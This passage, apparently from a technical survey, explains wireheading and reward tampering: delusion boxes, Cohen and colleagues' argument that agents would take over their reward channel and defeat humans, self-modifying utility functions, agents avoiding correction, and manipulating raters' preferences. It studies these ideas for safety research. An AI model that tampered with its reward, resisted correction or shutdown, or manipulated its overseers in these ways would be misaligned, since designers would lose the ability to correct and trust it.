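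Reward is also not guaranteed to have a value if the agent's inputs end. AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop printing, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. If the probabilities add up to 0.98, for example, that estimate is 0.02. Death in this sense differs from the replacement of the agent's code. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the simpleton still receives a reward of 0, whereas a dead agent receives no further percept and therefore no reward.

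### Removing the fixed input

*The Problem with AIXI* describes the fixed interface as a Cartesian barrier, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, through which only sensory bits and action bits can pass. Orseau and Ring's fully embedded model has no such barrier. Its utility function assigns a value to the agent based on a part of the environment that they call a window. This window could follow the agent's original code as it moves, or it could cover the whole environment. The boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear soon after they start to interact, and Orseau and Ring leave open which part of the overall computation is the agent.

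A designer who wanted a reward-seeker could point the window at the register, the learning program's memory or the bin, and each choice would give a different optimal agent. Orseau and Ring also show that no embedded reward-seeker can meet a natural standard of success, which is to do as well as every other agent in all environments, at least in the long run. If the environment contains the agent's code, it can treat different programs differently. For any given agent, there is therefore an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1.

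People often assumed that AIXI fails as an embedded agent, but Wyeth could find no solid formal proof before taking up the question with Hutter in 2025. Their variant, Joint AIXI, predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. It treats each action as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight. AIXI's choices are too complex for any hypothesis it considers to generate, so the usual learning guarantees don't apply.

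Wyeth and Hutter prove a failure to predict reward when an adversary chooses the actions. Their echo environment sends no observations, and the digit it returns is the agent's reward.

Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1 helps. The predictions then eventually become correct in every deterministic environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but they leave the question open. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* raises another problem for the version without rescaling. Joint AIXI is probably so hard to compute that its interaction with an environment is not guaranteed to stay within the class of processes its own model covers.

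These results make the claim about embeddedness more precise, but they concern how well an agent can learn when it also predicts its own actions, not which physical event counts as its reward. In joint AIXI, as in AIXI, each percept consists of an observation and a reward.

The same is true of the agent that Wyeth (2025) proposes as an improvement in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. In one example, a robot cleans up after a nuclear disaster in rooms where radiation can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would never learn to stay out, because it plans its future actions instead of predicting them. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth's agent plans only its next action and predicts the later ones, so it can learn that it will lose control in such a room. Predicting its own actions can also make the agent distrust itself needlessly. It might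 refuse to jump into the water and swim to a better island because it isn't sure it would choose to swim once it was in.

Wyeth also tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself will act almost optimally, but has since marked the theorem as broken. Even a successful proof would not have solved the delusion box problem, because the radiation corrupts the robot's actions, while the box alters the agent's percepts, and the agent still plans for whatever reward those percepts contain.

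## Why experience favours the signal over what it stands for

In Ring and Orseau's model, the agent's reward is by definition whatever number leaves the delusion box. An agent without such a definition would have to learn from experience what its reward depends on. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that experience can lead it to conclude that its reward depends on the signal rather than on what the signal stands for. Suppose people send an agent a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute this.

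Their example is a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a text-recognition program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so a later failure can't be due to a badly chosen measure of what people want. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says he dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful specification would avoid the problem. He thinks the problem comes from the physical process that delivers the reward.

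### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

The agent looks for a rule that explains its past rewards. The distal hypothesis is that the reward is the number the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. ("Proximal" means closer to the agent's own computation, and "distal" means further from it.) As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two numbers are the same, so every reward fits both hypotheses.

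More data of this kind doesn't help. By Bayes's rule, the odds between two hypotheses change only if they give different probabilities to what happened:

$$\frac{P(\text{distal}\mid\text{data})}{P(\text{proximal}\mid\text{data})}=\frac{P(\text{distal})}{P(\text{proximal})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{distal})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{proximal})}$$

For ordinary data the last fraction is 1, so an agent that starts out thinking the distal hypothesis nine times as likely as the proximal one will still think so after a million rewards.

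The hypotheses can still recommend different plans because they disagree about actions the agent hasn't tried. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives a definition that makes this difference exact. A world model "models" a feature of the real world with its reward output if, for every possible sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same probability distribution as that feature. Maximizing reward inside the model is then the same as maximizing the feature in the world.

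### Covering the display

The agent can distinguish between the hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Suppose the box displays 0.8 and the paper shows 0.3.

| Situation | Box displays | Camera sees | Distal prediction | Proximal prediction | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Paper in front of the box | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

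The result could not have favoured the distal hypothesis, that reward tracks the number on the box, because the box affects the reward only through the camera. The reward changes when the agent alters what the camera sees, even if the box stays the same, and it doesn't change when the box's number changes behind a piece of paper. Any test that makes the number on the box differ from the number the camera sees therefore counts against the distal hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that the agent would then concentrate on maximizing the number its camera sees.

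The test refutes only a rule for predicting which number the agent will receive. People may still have been using that number to tell the agent about the box, and an agent that understood this could dismiss the 0.3 as a false reading. So the argument holds only if the agent also treats every reward it receives as genuine evidence about its goal.

One of the interviewers suggests that designers could teach the agent not to favour the signal by covering the camera a few times during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the designers would need some signal, such as a button, to tell it so. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He adds that enough measures like this might make the proximal hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers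 it, and he would like people to find out whether that is feasible.

The agent could also assume that only a limited part of its evidence is false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies this assumption in a setting where the agent can learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. Suppose there are two states, each provides a report on the rewards of both, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. If the reports agree, they must be true, because at least one comes from an uncorrupted state. If they disagree, the agent knows that one of them is right but not which. The paper notes that its general impossibility result can be adapted to this setting, so extra reports aren't enough without some limit on the corruption. To use a similar assumption, the agent with the camera would have to assume that readings taken through a sheet of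 paper are the corrupt ones.

### What a test is worth

An agent that holds both hypotheses has a reason to test them only if it expects to gain more than the test costs. Take an invented case in which it currently gets 0.8 per step, has 100 steps left and gives the proximal hypothesis a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.1. The test uses up one step, so it costs at most the 0.8 that the agent would have earned. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can then hold a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera for the remaining 99 steps and get 0.2 more on each. If it is false, the agent goes back to work and gets 0.8 as before. The expected gain is

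$$0.1 \times 0.2 \times 99 = 1.98,$$

which is more than twice the maximum cost. In general, with credence *p*, current reward *r*, *n* steps left and a cost of *c*, the test is worthwhile if

$$p\,(1-r)\,(n-1) > c.$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the agent should test at any credence above about 0.04. The delusion-box threshold at the same reward is higher, about 0.83, because it assumes the agent must either always use the box or never use it, with no option of trying it once.

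An agent that already does well has less to gain. At a current reward of 0.95, the expected gain falls to 0.495, which is too small to justify giving up a whole step's reward but might still justify briefly holding up a sheet of paper.

### The six assumptions

Cohen goes through the paper's six assumptions in the interview with Hear This Idea:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do. If it didn't, it might never think of the camera as a separate possibility, and would simply repeat what had worked.
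2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If it didn't, it could hold both hypotheses indefinitely without testing them.
3. The agent doesn't start out with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis. If it did, *p* would be so small that no test was worth its cost, and the agent would go on treating the box as the source of its reward.
4. Testing is cheap. If it weren't, the agent would stay uncertain and act on whichever plan looked best under its mixture of beliefs.
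5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan for taking over the world probably exists. If none did, it could learn that the camera determines its reward but couldn't make its control of the camera secure.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. If it couldn't, people might be able to stop it.

The assumptions about taking over the world and defeating people affect whether the agent is dangerous, but not which hypothesis it adopts. Someone who thinks world takeover is impossible can still accept that the agent would come to believe the proximal hypothesis.

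Cohen argues that such an agent, if it can't take over the world, would gain little in the long run from obvious tampering, because people would switch it off. It might therefore go on improving the world while believing that only the camera matters, and we couldn't tell from its ordinary behaviour which hypothesis it held.

Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational planning, though he expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it. He also describes a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by whichever plausible world model gives it the worst outcome and asks a human mentor to act when every option looks bad. In the worked example, testing does worst if the distal hypothesis is true, because the agent gives up as much as 0.8 and gains nothing. A pessimistic agent that still took the distal hypothesis seriously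 would therefore have no reason to run the test, even with a credence of 0.5 in the proximal hypothesis.

### Priors that favour the intended reading

Cohen accepts that some agents, such as a chess program, will favour the distal hypothesis from the start. For the program, "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a hypothesis on which it is on Earth and gets reward when a particular computer records a win. It would also struggle to design a test between the two hypotheses, because its only actions are chess moves. But Cohen argues that an agent whose work already requires a detailed model of cameras and computers needs little extra complexity to represent the possibility that its reward depends on one of them.

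A moderate preference for the distal hypothesis may also not be enough to stop an agent with a long future from testing the alternative. If the agent in the worked example gave the alternative a credence of one in a thousand, it would need about 4,000 remaining steps for a test to be worth giving up 0.8 in reward. At one in a billion, it would need about four billion steps. Designers who rely on the prior therefore need to make it stronger the further ahead the agent plans.

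Cohen and colleagues (2021) try to build a suitable prior for an idealized agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. It chooses actions only to gain reward in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the operator can't do anything for BoMAI in the outside world until all of that episode's rewards have been given.

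These rewards are stored in computer memory, which somebody could change later. BoMAI might model its reward as what the operator gives or as what the computer has stored. Both hypotheses fit its experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. But if BoMAI modelled its reward as the stored number, it could have a reason to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that would alter a memory cell.

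The proposed prior penalizes hypotheses for the memory they need to simulate events during an episode. Other things being equal, each extra memory cell multiplies a hypothesis's weight by a number *β* between 0 and 1. If *β* is 0.1, for example, three extra cells make the hypothesis a thousand times less likely at the start. A model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards is expected to need more memory than one in which only the room matters, because it has to track those events while the episode runs instead of treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens.

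Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only "benign" models approaches 1 as *β* approaches 0. In a benign model, the episode's rewards don't depend on anything that BoMAI's actions in that episode cause outside the room. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model needs more memory than the true one. They offer only preliminary evidence for this assumption. Among ten simulated environments, the larger ones tended to need wider neural networks.

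Even if the assumption holds, the prior excludes one kind of tampering but doesn't pick out one meaning of "reward". The operator's opinion of an answer and the key the operator presses are both events inside the room, so a benign model could track either. BoMAI also has an incentive to give a convincing answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Costly tests and agents that don't plan

In the worked example, an agent with only five steps left would expect to gain 0.08 from the test and could lose 0.8. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent shouldn't run it, because experiments take up a larger share of the time it cares about. For agents that plan far ahead, he argues that a brilliant experimenter can usually find a test that sacrifices little reward.

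He also gives a reason for caution about short horizons. The end of an agent's horizon reaches it as a signal, just as reward does, so the agent might interfere with that signal too. Suppose an agent cares only about reward in the next hour, but could break the clock that ends the hour if it had an hour and a half. Its designers would have to ask both how long it needs to take over the world and how long it needs to break the clock.

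*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about model-free policy-gradient training, raises a different objection, that training on reward need not produce an agent that plans for reward. Cohen's reply begins with an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it must use its first few attempts at each game to learn what counts as success, and then act on what it has learned. It must therefore treat some observation, such as the on-screen score, as evidence about its goal. A physical process produces that observation, so the agent may be able to interfere with it.

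This reply is persuasive for agents that have to discover new goals while they act. It doesn't show that any particular training method will produce such an agent, and Cohen grants that a program for a narrow task might do well without reasoning about its goal. The reply also changes what "reward" refers to. For the game player, the signal is the score on the screen. Cohen's other example, a chatbot that tries to hear its user say "perfect, that's great", would have a reason to interfere with what its microphone picks up. Neither signal has to be the number that a training program uses to adjust weights.

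### How far inward the tests lead

Other hypotheses lie closer to the agent than the one about the camera. Cohen mentions that reward could be the number that travels down a wire after the text-recognition program has processed the picture. He and his interviewers also discuss a memory cell, which would play the part of the register in the can robot. The agent could separate each of these from the one before it by the same method:

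| What the agent does | Hypothesis it refutes | Hypotheses that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a different number in front of the box | Reward is what the box displays | Camera, program output, wire, register |
| Smudges a 0.1 so that the program reads it as 0.7 | Reward is the number in the camera's picture | Program output, wire, register |
| Feeds a different number into the wire | Reward is what the program outputs | Wire, register |
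| Overwrites the register after the wire's signal arrives | Reward is what the wire carries | Register |

In every row the reward follows the later link, provided that the learning program reads the register last. An agent that has held up a sheet of paper without running the further tests knows that its reward isn't simply the number on the box, but it can't tell from its data whether the reward is in the camera, the text-recognition program, the wire or the register.

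The agent may never have a reason to find out which hypothesis is true. Once it can hold a 1 in front of the camera, it can make the picture, the program's output, the wire and the register all carry a 1. It then gets the maximum reward under every hypothesis, so the term (1 − *r*) in the formula is zero and a further test gains nothing.

Security might still give the agent a reason to care, if the register were easier to protect than the camera. When his interviewers ask why the agent wouldn't just change a memory cell, Cohen answers that this would be a poor plan on its own, because people could switch the computer off the next day. If the agent also made the computer secure, changing the cell could be optimal under some hypotheses. But an agent that was already almost certain of maximum reward would have reason not to take its own computer apart, in case something broke. So two agents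 with the same experience but different priors could end up guarding different parts of the channel.

The agent can't keep moving its tests further inward forever, because it checks each hypothesis against its own record of past rewards. No observation could refute the hypothesis that reward is whatever enters this record. In a formal model the record is given as part of the agent's history, but a real computer might hold the same number in a register, in working memory and in a saved file. The agent might discover which copy its learning program uses by altering them one at a time, but it would have to read the result from that same copy.

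For an agent that runs the paper test and takes every reward at face value, "reward" now refers to something between the camera and the agent's record, rather than to the state of the world or the number on the box. The agent would need more tests to determine whether it refers to a single link there, and it may have no reason to run them.

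## Agents that can change their own reward function

The agent with the camera could change the input to its reward program, but not the program itself. A more capable agent might rewrite the program. Suppose the can robot finds the line of code that awards 1 for each can and could change it to award 1 for each second. Whether it has a reason to do so depends on which version of the code it uses to judge the change, since a future without cans would score highly under the new code but zero under the old code.

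### Predicting a score or applying it

Daniel Dewey drew this distinction in *Learning What to Value* (2011). A reinforcement learning agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected sum of the rewards it will receive. Dewey's alternative, the observation-utility maximizer, has a utility function *U* and applies it, while choosing, to each interaction history *h* that might follow:

$$\text{reward: }\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid a)\,[r_1+\cdots+r_m] \qquad \text{utility: }\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid a)\,U(h)$$

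The rewards in the first formula are entries in the history that some process has to produce later, and the agent may be able to influence that process. In the second formula, the agent calculates *U* now. Dewey's change matters when *U* depends on more than the reward entries, for instance on the agent's actions and observations.

Demski and Garrabrant describe the same choice in terms of hardware. If programmers reward AIXI by pressing a button, it has a reason to take control of the button. They could instead build the button into the agent, as a black box that calculates what reward people would want to give and even penalizes attempts to modify it. An agent that tries to maximize the box's output, and has an accurate model of its situation, would still try to take over the box. But if the agent uses the actual box to score the expected outcomes of its plans, plans to hack the box get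 low scores.

Suppose the can robot's box outputs 1 for each can collected, and the robot can either collect three cans or rewire the box to output 100. A robot that predicts the box's future output compares 3 with 100 and rewires it. A robot that uses the present box to score descriptions of both futures compares 3 with 0, because the rewired future has no cans in it, so it collects the cans. The first robot tries to bring about a high output, while the second uses the box's output to choose between futures. Either robot could have the box inside it, so putting the box there isn't enough to prevent rewiring.

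### Three ways to value a self-modification

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove a formal version of this contrast. At every step, their agent chooses both an ordinary action and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. They assume that the agent can make any such change at any time, which exaggerates its abilities, and that it knows what each change would do.

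Their example is a chess agent that types its moves into a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether the move was legal and who has won. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. Three kinds of agent put different values on this command:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{old policy}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Bigr]\\
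Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{old policy}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Bigr]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{new policy}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{t}(h_k)\Bigr]
\end{aligned}$$

Here *Q* is the value of an action at step *t*, *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, *u* with a subscript is the utility function in force at that step, and *γ* is the discount factor. "Old policy" means the agent predicts its future as if its current policy will keep choosing its actions, whatever it changes. "New policy" means it predicts the actions of the policy it would actually have after the change.

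The hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just afterwards. The ignorant agent scores every step with its present function but doesn't foresee how a change would affect its behaviour. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it foresees this effect.

Suppose that good play brings an average utility of 0.6 per step and that *γ* is 0.9. All three agents expect a total discounted utility of 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6 if they leave their utility functions alone. After the command, an agent would have no reason to play well, so suppose its moves would be worth only 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

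| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of setting utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The realistic agent's 1.5 is the sum of 0.6 for the move it makes along with the command and 0.9, after discounting, for all the bad moves that follow.

A theorem generalizes each row. It is optimal for the hedonistic agent to set its utility to 1 at every step, since no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − *γ*). Its ordinary actions can then be arbitrarily bad. Everitt and colleagues leave open whether it would mind being switched off. It might not, but at worst it would care only about surviving to go on enjoying its high utility. They point to computer viruses as simple survival agents that are already hard to stop.

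The theorem shows that the ignorant agent calculates the same value whichever self-modification it chooses. It therefore has no reason to modify itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage itself by accident. In this framework, a Mars rover that drove into a rock and broke its computer would have modified its own policy.

The main theorem is that if the realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its first utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function. The proof goes one step at a time. If a successor policy would act worse than the original after some percept, adopting it has a lower expected value than keeping the original, because the agent gives every possible percept some probability. An optimal agent therefore doesn't adopt that successor. The same argument then applies at the next step.

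Stephen Omohundro had already argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber had concluded, as Hibbard reports, that agents able to modify their own code would not choose a utility function incompatible with their current one. Hibbard had proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is also true of ignorant agents. The 2016 theorem gives a stronger guarantee, that all optimal policies of a realistic agent make at most harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster. It assumes that the agent's utility function and its beliefs about the environment don't depend on the modifications themselves, and it covers only situations that the agent's own actions can lead to.

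A realistic agent can still tamper with its reward. The chess agent's initial utility function is the reward in its latest percept. A realistic version would keep this function, and reprogramming the chess software to send a reward of 1 after every move would score highly under it, as using the delusion box did for Ring and Orseau's agent. Everitt and colleagues reserve "wireheading" for this kind of tampering and call the change to the utility function a hedonistic self-modification.

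As with the delusion box, the prediction for a physical agent depends on how the modeller classifies the program that computes the agent's reward. The agent leaves the program alone if it counts as the agent's utility function, but has a reason to rewrite it if it counts as part of the environment.

### A reward function with settings

Everitt and colleagues, whose paper on reward tampering introduced the distinction between implemented and intended reward functions, take the second view and put the editable function in the environment. They write the reward function as *R*(*S*; Θ), where *S* is the state of the world and Θ is the settings that determine how the function scores a state. At each step, the agent receives *R*(*S*; Θ) computed with the implemented function's current settings. These can change between steps because the user updates them or the agent interferes, while the designers'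 intended function has its own fixed settings.

Causal influence diagrams show where an agent could have a reason to interfere. They have squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximizes, circles for everything else, and arrows for possible influence. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only as a means to reward. An agent can have the instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to its reward. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, two such paths lead from its first action to its next reward:

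$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\qquad A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2$$

The left-hand path in the diagram shows the agent getting more reward by changing the world, as its designers hoped, and the right-hand path shows it getting more by changing the settings of its reward function. The diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow only marks a possible influence. For example, an agent whose reward function already gave every state the maximum reward would gain nothing by changing it.

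Current-reward-function optimisation removes that path. At step *k*, the agent judges every future state with the settings in force at step *k*:

$$\text{ordinary: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-function: }\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

The agent's objective uses the reward function's present settings, which are already in place when the agent acts, so it can't influence them. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on Gödel machines, and it is close to Demski and Garrabrant's advice to evaluate plans with the agent's actual utility function.

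### Rocks and diamonds

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At every step the reward is

$$R = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

The grid has one diamond and two rocks. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the right reward settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent starts with the opposite settings by mistake. If it walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both settings. Two other tiles each represent one setting, and stepping on a tile switches its setting between −1 and +1.

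The paper describes what each kind of agent does but doesn't calculate the totals. The table gives the reward per step once everything is in place, according to three versions of the reward function. These values hold if the agent has time to carry out any plan and all three objects fit in the goal area.

| Plan | By the starting settings | By the settings then in force | By the intended settings |
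|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and gather both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Visit the user and gather the diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch the diamond setting to +1 and gather everything | 1 | 3 | −1 |

An ordinary agent maximizes the rewards in the middle column because those are the ones it will receive. It switches the diamond setting and gathers everything, earning 3 per step. If the detour to the tile takes four steps, each of which would otherwise have earned 2, the detour increases its total reward if more than twelve steps remain when it sets out.

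A current-function agent that foresees its later behaviour chooses the behaviour with the highest value in the column for the starting settings. It leaves the settings tiles alone, because changing them would lead it to gather everything, which is worth only 1 under the starting settings. It gathers the two rocks instead. This agent has no incentive to rewrite its reward function, but it scores −2 per step by the designers' measure, while the agent that tampered scores −1.

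The outcome would be better if the settings were right from the start. The current-function agent would then gather the diamond for 1 per step and leave the rock setting alone, because switching it and gathering everything would be worth −1. The ordinary agent would still tamper to get its reward of 3. Current-function optimisation protects whatever function the agent has, so its value to the designers depends on how good that function is.

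Whether the ordinary agent's behaviour counts as "tampering" also depends on how the designers describe the grid. Without their labels, the grid is a world in which stepping on certain tiles leads to more reward, and an agent that steps on them is solving the task it was given. Everitt and colleagues accept that nobody can identify reward function tampering in a standard model of a task until somebody specifies which part of the environment is the reward function and what the agent should leave alone.

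### Resisting correction or ignoring it

The agent that gathers rocks also avoids the user, because the user would change its settings and it would then gather the diamond, which is worth −1 by its present settings. An agent has a stronger reason to prevent a correction the more reliably it foresees the correction's effects. The realistic agents of the 2016 paper have the same problem. Everitt and colleagues note that these agents would resist designers who wanted to fix a badly specified utility function. If the agents were built to explore at random occasionally, or to keep learning what to value, they might modify themselves to stop doing so.

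A current-function agent can instead ignore the possibility that its settings will change. At every step it plans as if its present settings will determine all its future actions. It expects to gather two rocks whether or not it crosses the user's tile, so it has no reason to avoid the tile. The user's tile is directly below the agent's starting position, with a wall to the right, so the shortest route goes over it. The agent takes that route, and the user corrects the settings. From then on the agent plans with the corrected settings and gathers the diamond.

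This agent accepts correction but doesn't seek it. If the user's tile were in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there. It also plans inconsistently over time. It might spend many steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, spend just as many pushing them out to make room for diamonds.

The agent's objective has the same form as the ignorant value function, which uses the present utility function and assumes that the present policy will keep choosing the agent's actions. In the 2016 paper this looks like a defect, because an agent that is indifferent to being modified might damage itself. Here the same indifference lets the user change the agent's reward function. Designers have to choose between an agent that guards its reward function against accidents and one that lets them edit it.

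Common learning algorithms may already differ in whether they account for changes to the reward function. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA naturally do. SARSA learns the value of a state from the action the agent actually takes next. Q-learning instead uses the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it, and may naturally ignore the changes.

Both designs also assume that the settings don't directly affect anything else in the world, and that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not its own settings. If other agents could read an agent's settings, it might change them to convince the others that it would cooperate. The agent that foresees changes must also assume that the settings carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise it might edit them just to learn something useful from the user's reaction.

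Designers could also compensate the agent with extra reward for accepting a change. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a corrective reward that the agent receives when its reward function switches, equal to the expected reward it loses by the switch. If the agent expected 20 more reward from rocks and now expects 10 from diamonds, the correction is 10. If it had prepared for the switch and could expect 15 from diamonds, the correction would be only 5. The agent therefore gains nothing by preventing the switch, causing it or preparing for it. But the agent also expects to lose nothing by deleting the correction from its own code, so it has no reason to keep the correction. The paper therefore calls the correction unstable.

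### When the function comes from people

In the grid, the user knows the right settings and needs only a moment to enter them. Designers more often want the agent to learn its reward function from people over time. Dewey's own proposal was an agent that is uncertain between several utility functions and weights each by its probability given the history so far:

$$\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

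The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone bringing someone a sandwich, which could go to their home or workplace. To choose, the drone considers each possible future along with what it would believe by then about the person's wishes. This gives it a reason to find out where the person wants the sandwich and, depending on how it forms its beliefs, may also give it a reason to influence the answer.

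The rocks and diamonds example shows the difference. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.8 to the user wanting only diamonds and 0.2 to the user wanting only rocks. It can ask a neutral question, which reveals what the user wants, or a leading question, which this user always answers with "rocks".

- An agent that adopts the answer as its reward function expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 per step from the neutral question and 2 from the leading one. It asks the leading question.
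- An agent that treats the answer as evidence about what the user wanted all along, and knows how this user responds, learns nothing from the leading question. It would then do best to gather the diamond, which is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The neutral question is still worth 1.2, so it asks that.

The second agent can't expect to shift its own beliefs in a direction it likes. Before it asks the neutral question, it assigns probability 0.8 to learning that the user wants diamonds, the same probability it already assigned to the user wanting them. For the first agent, the choice of question determines the result. The paper on indifference calls an event unriggable if the agent's policy can't change its probability, and by that standard the first agent can rig its own reward function. The underlying reason, according to Armstrong (2015) in *Motivated Value Selection*, is that an agent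 learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and how likely it is to manipulate the process. He reports that the problem has a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, but warns that this may be too restrictive for agents in general.

Difficulties remain even if the agent judges everything by its current reward function. If that function is only its best guess so far, an agent that foresees changes to the function will try to stop learning, and one that ignores them has no reason to ask the user anything. The designers could instead give the agent a permanent function that refers to people, such as "do what the user wants", but the agent might then keep the function intact and change what the user wants. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. An agent with the goal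 of satisfying people's preferences could have a reason to hand out the drug, because the new preferences would be easy to satisfy.

In their example, the goal stays the same and still refers to the person's preferences, but the agent can control what those preferences are. Similarly, when a reward channel includes human raters, a language model that wanted high ratings could get them without touching any software if it could change what the raters approve of. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for influencing how a reward function is trained or updated, and count it as a form of reward function tampering. An agent could do this by manipulating the user or, for example, by forging an update from its manufacturer that replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward.

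### The easy problem and the hard one

Demski distinguishes the easy wireheading problem, in which the agent is given a utility function, from the hard one, in which it learns from human feedback. In the easy case, the agent can apply that function to any future it can predict, including futures in which it has tampered with the function. In the hard case, the agent has only evidence from people, and it can affect both the people and the evidence. The designers have to give it what Demski calls a stable pointer to value, which is an indirect reference to what people value that doesn't reward the agent for altering whatever the reference points to.

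An agent trying to learn what humans want has to reliably identify "humans" in the world. Demski and Garrabrant ask how it would do this, and warn that merely decent object recognition could lead back to wireheading.

Everitt and colleagues examine two designs that could serve as such pointers. A direct learning agent treats the intended reward function as fixed but unknown, and everything people say or do as evidence about it, like the agent that asked the neutral question. Under assumptions similar to those for current-function agents, it can have no reason to influence the evidence except to make it more informative. Even this can go wrong, since the agent might forcefully interrogate the user to get better evidence.

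In the other design, the agent pursues the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a harmless policy. In the grid, this policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user updates the reward function can work out that the user would have set it to reward diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Its actual behaviour can't change what would have happened under the harmless policy.

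The paper on indifference applies the same idea to a robot at a concert venue. The robot gives wristbands to visitors who seem to be over 18 and later serves drinks to people who have one. If it gets rewards for both jobs together, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. The remedy is to base the reward for serving drinks on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to visitors it believes to be old enough.

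Both designs still depend on getting something right in advance. A robot that goes by what would have happened under the harmless policy may disregard a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under that policy. Everitt and colleagues propose making the agent ignore possible changes to the learning process, just as a current-function agent can ignore changes to its settings. If the learning started to go wrong, the user could then switch it off without the agent resisting, and set the reward function by hand.

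Direct learning needs an assumption about how people's behaviour depends on what they want, for example that they usually choose what serves their goals. The designers have to supply this assumption, because the agent never observes the intended reward function or the intended rewards and so can't learn it from its data. Two agents given the same answers by the same user could settle on different reward functions because they started from different assumptions, and neither would ever receive an intended reward that could show which was wrong. Evidence that the agent has tampered with is unlikely to fit such an assumption.

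## Rewards defined over the world instead of the signal

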